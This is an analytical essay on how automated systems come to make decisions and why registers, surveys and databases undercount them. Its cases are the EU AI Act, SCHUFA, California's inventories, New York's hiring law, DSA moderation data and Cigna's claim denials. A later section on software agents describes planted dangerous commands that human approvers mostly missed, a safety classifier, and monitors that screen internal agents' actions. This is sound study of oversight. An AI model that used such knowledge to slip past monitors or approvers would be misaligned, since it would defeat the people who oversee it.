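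Hawley suggests that a system's use may matter more than its algorithm in deciding whether to call it AI. Under the EU's AI Act, a system must first qualify as AI by how it works, and its use then determines how strict the rules are. A program that refuses housing benefit by applying rules that officials wrote may not qualify, in which case the Act's rules for sensitive uses would not apply to it.

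### Exemptions for minor tasks

The strictest rules for products that remain legal cover "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system with one of these uses if it poses no significant risk and is meant to do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
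- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make

The law firm Freshfields gives the example of software that turns unstructured text into structured data. A program that copies applicants' exam results into a table might qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants by their chance of success wouldn't. Systems that profile people never qualify.

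Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve each result, because a human reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. Nor can it divide a system into small parts and exempt each one. If one module extracts exam results, a second scores them and a third sorts the scores, the Commission will treat all three as a single system when their combined output materially influences the decision.

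Providers first assess for themselves whether a system is exempt. The Act requires them to document that assessment and enter the exempted system in an EU database. The European Commission proposed dropping the database entry, which would have made exempted systems harder to count, but its draft guidelines of May 2026 still have a section on registering them.

According to the European Commission, high-risk systems already in use before 2 August 2026 are covered by the rules only if their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a private lender could keep an old system outside the rules as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. This exemption will leave long-established systems out of the count, but lawmakers often exempt existing products, so it doesn't show that anyone has stopped thinking of these systems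 as AI.

### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their obligations and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender turned down one applicant, who then asked SCHUFA to explain the applicant's score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

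EU data protection law gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges interpreted "decision" broadly and relied on a German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

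The court then considered what would happen if, as SCHUFA argued, the score were only preparation and the bank's refusal the only decision. People could lose their protection whenever one company did the calculation and another acted on it. The applicant couldn't demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have decided anything. The bank would owe one but usually couldn't give it, since it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The court called this a risk of circumvention and a gap in legal protection.

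The SCHUFA ruling is a good counterexample to the idea that people stop seeing a judgment once software makes it. Credit scoring was decades old, and SCHUFA described the scores it sold as mere information, but the judges looked at what happened to applicants and called the score a decision. They didn't need to ask whether SCHUFA used AI. SCHUFA has said it uses logistic regression, so its score could count as an automated decision under data protection law and still fall outside the AI Act, if the Commission meant to exclude regression.

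A lender may avoid the ruling if it can show that its staff often depart from the score, so records of what staff actually do are important. The ruling also did not create a list of such scores, and judges looked at this one because somebody complained about it.

### California's two inventories

In 2023 California passed a law that requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" in state agencies. Besides software that people call AI, the law covers statistical modelling and data analytics that produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the output supports or replaces a human decision that materially affects people. A system is high-risk if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, jobs, health care or criminal justice. The law excludes spam filters, calculators and databases.

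The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the first inventory, surveyed 204 agencies. None of the 198 that replied reported a high-risk system.

Journalists already knew of systems that seemed to qualify. CalMatters (2025), a news site that covers the state government, pointed out that the corrections department gave most prisoners a score for their risk of reoffending. At the end of 2020, the Employment Development Department paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after software from Thomson Reuters scored applicants for fraud. A state analysis later found about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. Agencies only had to report systems they had used in the past year, so the fraud case was too old to prove the inventory wrong.

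The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six systems in use, including that fraud software.

| System | Agency | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Uses a 74-question interview to recommend rehabilitation programmes |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections | Predicts whether someone will be arrested for a felony within three years of release |
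| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole |
| Proctorio | State University | Flags possible cheating in online exams |
| Turnitin | State University | Estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a student's work |
| UI Fraud Detect | Employment Development | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk |

At least one of these systems, the Static Risk Assessment, comes very close to making the decision itself. It gives people a score from 1 to 5 based on fixed facts such as age, gender and past convictions, and anyone with a 5 is barred from the state's community re-entry programmes. Corrections staff can't change an automated score, so a prisoner who thinks it is wrong has to appeal to the county that reported the criminal record.

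The rise from zero to six doesn't mean that California had automated more decisions. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) reports that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. What changed was that the technology department interviewed agencies about their answers, though only those that had reported a high-risk system.

Six agencies withdrew seven systems they had initially reported. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, since one system was for traffic research and another protected computers from attack. The agency for health care access withdrew its funding portal partly because the portal used no machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to determine eligibility. California's broad definition can still exclude a program that decides who gets money by applying fixed rules.

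The list is probably still incomplete. *Why California's AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), a CalMatters guest commentary by the researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, names two missing systems. One assesses disabled people for home care and has led to cuts in their services, and the other sorts people on the state's public health insurance by predicted risk. Copeland and Glaberson had also asked for the data behind the first inventory and received a single spreadsheet with "no" beside each agency.

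### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

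impact ratio = selection rate of a group / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.6. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination.

The definition resembles California's, except that in New York the tool must "substantially" assist or replace human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer who gives the score and the interview equal weight.

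To test what job seekers could find, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs didn't "substantially" assist their decisions. An outsider can't tell these employers from those who ignored the law, which is what Wright and colleagues meant by "null compliance". The state comptroller's December 2025 audit gives a better idea of how much the city missed. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

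### How a question changes a count

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau used to ask whether a business had recently used AI "in producing goods or services". About 10 per cent said yes in late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 18 per cent. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its adverts could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. If AI use didn't change in between, the old question missed about four in nine of the businesses that used AI.

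How a survey weights and samples firms can change the result even more. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* cites an estimate from the same survey that 5.4 per cent of American firms used AI in February 2024. When firms were weighted by their number of workers, the figure was about 20 per cent. In a later comparison, the Census Bureau reported about 9 per cent and the consulting firm McKinsey 72 per cent. Economists put this gap down to McKinsey's sample, which contained too many large corporations.

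These differences can all arise without anyone changing their mind about what AI is. A researcher who saw a reported rate fall from 18 to 10 per cent could easily blame the AI effect when the bureau had only gone back to its old question. Brookings also warns that people who answer such surveys interpret "AI" differently and, as Gallup's results suggest, may not know they are using it.

### Why systems go uncounted

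The table shows how well the documents support five explanations for an undercount.

| Explanation | EU AI Act | California | New York City | Census survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow drafting | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong |
| Ignorance of the systems | None | Only at the technology department | Untested | Possible |
| Secrecy | None | Some | Untested | None |
| Cost of compliance | Explains the delay, not the definition | Weak | Plausible | None |
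| Reclassification | Some | Weak | None | None |

Narrow drafting can explain only part of what happened in California. The law doesn't list unemployment benefits among the areas it names, so the employment department may have thought its fraud software didn't count. The same reasoning doesn't work for the corrections department, because the law names both scores and criminal justice. Officials also seem to have read the law more narrowly than it was written. The transport department said that one of its systems didn't "substantially assist" decisions, although the law covers any system that assists them. That system only informed research, but the same reading could let another agency leave out a score that staff use every day.

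The corrections department probably knew about its own systems, since state regulations require it to use both COMPAS and the Static Risk Assessment. But the technology department's chief technology officer told CalMatters that he knew only what agencies reported, and that even where a contract existed, his department didn't know whether or how an agency used the system.

The employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the fraud software, because it didn't want to help criminals. That is a reason to hide the details from the public, but not to answer "no" in a state survey. A year later, the department described the software in the public inventory without revealing how it scores a claim.

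The best evidence that cost matters comes from Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It postponed the rules for hiring, credit and similar uses from August 2026 to December 2027. California legislative staff had estimated that a separate bill requiring risk assessments of such systems would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. That estimate is hard to reconcile with an inventory that lists none, but it doesn't show that any agency answered "no" to save money. A New York employer has a more obvious motive, because a published impact ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected candidate sue.

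The Commission's remark about long use is the best support for reclassification, the explanation closest to the AI effect. A weaker hint comes from California, where the corrections department lists replacing "subjective judgment" with an actuarial system as a benefit of COMPAS. This suggests that officials see the score as an alternative to judgment rather than a machine's judgment, but the same entry explains how staff can override the score. Copeland and Glaberson worry that inventories themselves make automated decisions seem a normal part of government, which would be a kind of renormalization, but they offer no measurements.

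California's corrections department left COMPAS out of the first inventory and reported it in the second, after at least ten years of using it. If reclassification were the main cause in the state, we would expect the opposite, with agencies reporting a system while it was new and leaving it out once they were used to it.

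## Records of decisions that machines in practice make

Even a complete register of AI systems would list programs without showing how many decisions each one makes. A fraud filter that refuses a million payments a year gets one entry, and so does a filter that an agency tried only once. To see how much judgment has passed to machines, we need records of individual outcomes and of who or what decided them. We also need some idea of which outcomes involve judgment.

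### Two ideas of judgment

Ten years after ELIZA, Weizenbaum published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. According to Just Tech's short summary of the same name, he distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a matter of computation and can eventually be programmed, while choosing depends on judgment, which can take account of nonmathematical factors such as emotions. Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but thought we should never let computers make important decisions, because they would always lack compassion and wisdom.

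His conclusion doesn't depend on how well a machine performs. He would object to a sentencing program even if it agreed with the best judges in every case. Better machines therefore can't narrow what qualifies as judgment in this sense, but instances of it are very hard to count. Some officials feel no compassion, and we can't tell from a file whether the one who signed it did.

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) define judgment more narrowly in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, as determining payoffs, or how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. Machines in their model only predict which situation holds, so judgment is left to people.

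A bank that screens card payments shows how this works. Suppose that it earns £2 when it approves a genuine payment, loses £98 when it approves a fraudulent one, and gains and loses nothing when it refuses. If p is the probability that a payment is genuine, the bank should approve when

2p − 98(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 0.98. The program predicts p, but a manager had to supply the 2 and the 98. She may also decide that refusing an honest customer does £3 worth of harm. The right-hand side then becomes −3p, and the threshold falls to about 0.95. The bank would refuse a payment with p = 0.97 under her first set of values and approve it under her second.

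This is a real division of labour, since the manager cannot learn from a prediction of fraud how much a customer's embarrassment matters. But she makes her judgment once, and the program then applies it to millions of payments. Agrawal and his co-authors find that when there are many possible situations, the effect of better prediction on the importance of judgment depends a great deal on whether better prediction makes automatic decisions possible.

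Under their definition, judgment can pass from people to a machine unnoticed when nobody works out the payoffs. The bank might train its program on past staff decisions, so that it predicts what the staff would have done. Its output then includes some valuation of customers' embarrassment that nobody ever stated. Calling that output a prediction is accurate but misleading, because the program has taken over the part that the definition left to people. Much the same happens when the manager leaves and her successors treat 0.98 as a technical setting. For counting delegated judgment, the most useful question is whether a person who could have reached a different conclusion actually considered the case.

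### Content moderation in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to give users a reason for removing or restricting content, such as posts or product listings. Platforms must also send each statement of reasons to a public database and say whether they automated the decision. The form records automation rather than AI, so a decision made with an old list of banned words counts the same way as one made with a language model.

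In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed about 3.80 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days. Platforms had described 43 per cent of the decisions as fully automated, or roughly 1.6 billion decisions, 9 million a day. If moderators spent ten seconds on each, the platforms would need more than 3,000 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Large technology companies could afford that many moderators, so they presumably automate these decisions to save money and time, not because people couldn't make them.

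People did not necessarily make the other 57 per cent of decisions, because platforms can also describe a decision as partially automated. That category covers both a moderator who thought hard about a post that software had flagged and one who clicked "remove" without reading it. Platforms report separately on the form whether software found the content.

The database also covers only restrictions. If a program examines a million posts and removes ten thousand, the database omits its 990,000 decisions to leave a post up. Delisting a phone case and closing a journalist's account each count as one statement. Google Shopping has filed a very large share of the entries, mostly about product listings. The most common ground platforms give is "other violation" of their own terms, which gives little idea of how much judgment a decision took.

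Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) analysed 131 million statements from November 2023 and concluded that platforms have a lot of discretion over what they disclose in the database. They call the arrangement "automated transparency", and *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) describes how the statements go into the database automatically. So in most cases software records whether a person took part in the decision. Early entries from the big social networks didn't always match the networks' own published reports.

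Like the SCHUFA ruling, the law behind the database requires someone to answer for a machine's decision. When a program removes a user's post, the user now has a right to know why. Few platforms gave reasons consistently when people did more of the moderation. The user can also complain, and the platform may not settle the complaint by automated means alone.

### Insurance claims that doctors signed in batches

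In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a vitamin D deficiency. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". One of the company's medical directors signed the denial letter.

In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna reached such decisions. The company had a list of the diagnoses for which it would cover each test or procedure. Software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each claim with the list. If the diagnosis and procedure didn't match, the software sent the claim to a medical director. Former Cigna doctors said that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said that it took only 10 seconds to sign 50.

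According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The director who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. At 1.2 seconds each, that would have taken her about 40 hours.

An average could conceal some careful reviews, but not many. If T is the time that a doctor spent on a claim, Markov's inequality gives

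P(T ≥ t) ≤ 1.2 / t

with t in seconds. At most 4 per cent of the claims can have received thirty seconds of a doctor's time, and at most 2 per cent a full minute, even if the doctors spent no time at all on the rest.

Cigna (2023) replied that the reporters had misrepresented a simple process for speeding up payments to doctors. In a fuller reply, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims, and that the denials were less than 1 per cent of all its claims. Patients had already received their treatment, and doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it repeatedly declined to go into detail.

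Both sets of figures can be true. If the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6 per cent, the software handled about 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without involving a doctor. A full count of the software's decisions would include these payments, though few patients would contest them. Cigna's percentages show what share of claims was denied, but not how carefully anyone reviewed the denials.

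People at Cigna did exercise judgment when they drew up the list, like the manager who set the bank's payoffs. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage that the company had always paid for. They estimated that the change would lead to 17,800 refusals and save about $2.4 million a year, and would "create a negative customer experience". They then added the test. But American insurance rules often also require someone to judge whether the general rule suits the particular patient, and the former doctors' accounts suggest that nobody did.

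Van Terheyden's case shows why the second judgment matters. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after he took the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been necessary. Cigna had estimated that 5 per cent of patients would appeal. If that was right, nobody looked again at about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials.

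We can't tell from appeals how many of the denials were wrong. In a later report, ProPublica described a letter to Cigna from Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives. She cited a reversal rate of about 80 per cent for a different kind of review, done before treatment. But people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so the rate among those who didn't appeal could be much lower.

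Cigna said that PxDx "does not involve algorithms, artificial intelligence, or machine learning", and in a court filing Cigna (2025) again denied that it is an "algorithm". Few people in any decade would have called a table of matching codes AI, so that part of the denial is reasonable. Denying that PxDx is an algorithm is much less reasonable, since computer scientists use that word for any definite procedure, including one that compares two codes. Cigna had an obvious motive for the denial, because patients were suing it for letting an algorithm decide, and familiarity with the technology doesn't seem to have played much of a part.

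The label made little difference to the judge, Dale Drozd. Courthouse News reports that he let part of the patients' lawsuit proceed because Cigna's own terms required a medical director to assess whether a procedure was necessary. Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement because they controlled PxDx. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* quotes Drozd's reply that this reading would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and that this conflicts with the plan's plain language.

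Drozd ruled on the patients' allegations before either side had presented evidence. In August 2026 the two sides were still exchanging documents, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Those pages may show how often a doctor looked at a mismatched claim and decided to pay it, which is the most important number still missing.

### How people supervise software agents

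A software agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running commands or sending messages. For most of its history, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked the user to approve each action by default, so its logs record in unusual detail how people delegate.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

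That is plausible, and a good manager does something similar with a new employee. But the study included only people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who disliked delegating had probably quit long before that, and some of the rise may come from their absence rather than from growing trust. Users also interrupted for different reasons. In about a third of cases they supplied missing information or corrections, but in 17 per cent the agent was too slow or was doing too much.

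A high approval rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of requests to carry out an action. Most of these actions are harmless, so someone who read every request carefully might approve about as many. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's proposed plans, so they don't approve everything it proposes.

To find out how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which the system would never actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.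 Anthropic's automatic check, a classifier that judges whether an action is safe, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify letting the classifier replace the user's approval, so the company had an interest in the comparison. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, real users would have to differ greatly from the testers for 13.6 per cent to become reliable supervision.

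From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscriptions used the classifier by default. The agent goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. A count of fully automated approvals would have jumped that month. But if most users had been clicking "yes" without reading, the machine was already making these decisions in practice, and the change mainly made the record more accurate. It may also have made the work safer, which is the purpose of requiring human approval.

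### Who decides when machines write code

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Anthropic has since reported a much higher share for Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts it at 80 per cent, and The Decoder puts it at over 90 per cent. Google and Anthropic both sell coding tools, and outsiders can't check these figures.

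Such percentages depend on the denominator. The Next Web reports that Claude Code produces 2.6 million public commits (saved sets of changes) a week on the code-hosting site GitHub. That is 4.5 per cent of public commits, but less than 1 per cent of the 275 million commits, apparently including private ones, that GitHub processes each week. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) puts Claude Code's share at 77 per cent of the public work that it could attribute to a coding agent. It also warns that it had to count different agents' work in different units.

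A machine's share of the code written can differ from its share of the decisions made. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) tries to measure the decisions directly, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Decisions about what to do counted as planning, and decisions about how to do it counted as execution. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

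Claude therefore does much more than type out what people have decided, but the method has weaknesses. It gives every decision the same weight, although a decision about how to store passwords can matter more than most plans. It also depends on which decisions the model classifies as "meaningful". If people come to see the choice of a programming language as trivial, and the model learns this from them, that choice will disappear from the list. Claude's measured share would then fall even if it made as many choices as before, and the AI effect would have distorted a statistic that someone might use to detect it.

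People who know more about a task delegate more of it. Claude took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with about 5 for a novice. Experts probably write instructions that the agent can follow for longer, so a long chain of unsupervised actions can be a sign that the user applied a lot of judgment at the start.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*.

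| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing | Below 10% for AL0 to AL2 together |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close direction | Over 90% at AL3 or above |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | Everything, with no person involved | None |

In February the share at the "leads" level had been under 1 per cent. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Anthropic based the ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, and the company has said that its own models made them. Records written at the time are better evidence than staff impressions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and such questions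 are hard to answer accurately. But the people who wrote the Slack messages weren't trying to record who decided what, and a task can count as "led" by Claude whether its supervisor read the results closely or only glanced at them.

Anthropic's figures on monitoring come closer to a count of individual decisions. In August, according to Mint, the company's busiest internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at once. Automatic monitors checked every action beforehand and blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 out of a billion. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person. Machines therefore did nearly all the routine checking of the agents' actions, although Claude "led" only about a quarter of the research.

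Some signs suggest that people now describe coding as routine. The Next Web's article calls writing code "the easy part", and Anthropic's study concludes that agents make a coding background matter less for programming successfully. In sessions that produced code, people in each of the ten largest occupations had a success rate within seven percentage points of software engineers' rate. This resembles what happened with calculating machines at the Nautical Almanac Office, where much of the thinking passed from the people doing the sums to the man who planned them.

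The evidence is still limited. A journalist's phrase doesn't show that anyone has changed their mind, and nobody seems to have asked programmers the same question before and after they started using agents. Anthropic's data also show that knowledge still matters, though understanding the problem matters more than knowing how to write a program. Novices met the study's strictest standard of success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate knowledge of the task.

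At Anthropic, people now spend so much time checking Claude's code that human review has become the bottleneck. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, explains why. If writing code takes a share w of the total time and a machine does it k times as fast, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − w) + w / k]

If writing code used to take 60 per cent of the time and becomes ten times as fast, the whole job is only about 2.2 times as fast. Even if writing were instant, the job would be only 2.5 times as fast. After that, a company can save time only on the rest of the work, including review, and a hurried reviewer could end up signing code much as Cigna's doctors signed denials.

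### Counting the decisions of an imaginary agency

Suppose a public agency makes 100,000 decisions a year about benefits. Its software settles 20,000 automatically. In another 50,000, the software proposes a result and an official signs the decision, following the proposal 98 per cent of the time. Officials decide the remaining 30,000 without the software.

If the software applies fixed rules, it may not count as AI, so a register of AI systems could show that AI was involved in none of these decisions. A count of fully automated decisions, like the figure on the front page of the EU's moderation database, would give 20 per cent. The outcome matches the software's output in 69 per cent of cases, which include all 20,000 automatic ones and 49,000 of the signed ones.

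The last figure is an upper limit on the share of outcomes that the software's output determined, because the records show only that the official and the software agreed. Officials may have read many of the 49,000 files carefully and agreed with the proposal for good reasons, as conscientious officials often would if the software was good.

The agency can narrow the range by slipping wrong proposals into the officials' work, as Anthropic's researchers did with dangerous commands. Say that the software settles a signed case if the official would have signed a wrong proposal too. If m is the share of planted errors that officials sign, the number of decisions the software settles is about

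20,000 + 50,000 × m

If officials catch 80 per cent of the errors, m is 0.2 and the total is 30,000. If they do no better than Anthropic's testers, m is 0.864 and the total is 63,200.

| What someone counts | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by registered AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Fully automated decisions | 20,000 | 20% |
| Decisions the software settles, if officials catch 80% of planted errors | 30,000 | 30% |
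| Decisions the software settles, if they catch 13.6% | 63,200 | 63% |
| Outcomes that match the software's output | 69,000 | 69% |

With 500 planted errors and a true m of 0.2, chance could shift the estimate of m by about 3.5 percentage points either way. The choice of errors matters more, because officials will notice a pension for a six-year-old but may miss a wrongly calculated income. The agency should therefore plant the kinds of mistakes its software really makes. It also has to correct the planted cases before anyone receives a letter.

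In a blind review, officials decide a random sample of the 50,000 cases without seeing the software's proposal. Suppose they reach the same result as the software in 90 per cent of them. Officials who see the proposal match it 98 per cent of the time, so showing it moves about 8 per cent of the outcomes, or 4,000 decisions, towards the software's answer. Some of these changes may be improvements, because a good proposal can remind an official of a rule she had forgotten.

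The two methods can give very different numbers for the same office because they measure different things. Officials who sign everything might still have reached 90 per cent of the same results by themselves. They weren't in control of those decisions, just as a passenger asleep in a taxi doesn't control the route even if the driver takes the one she would have chosen.

Neither method covers the 30,000 cases that officials decide alone. If the software chooses which cases to send them, it has some influence on those decisions too. The methods also can't show how much judgment the 20,000 automatic decisions required. If the software only renews bus passes for everyone over 66, it may have taken over a lot of work that required almost no judgment.
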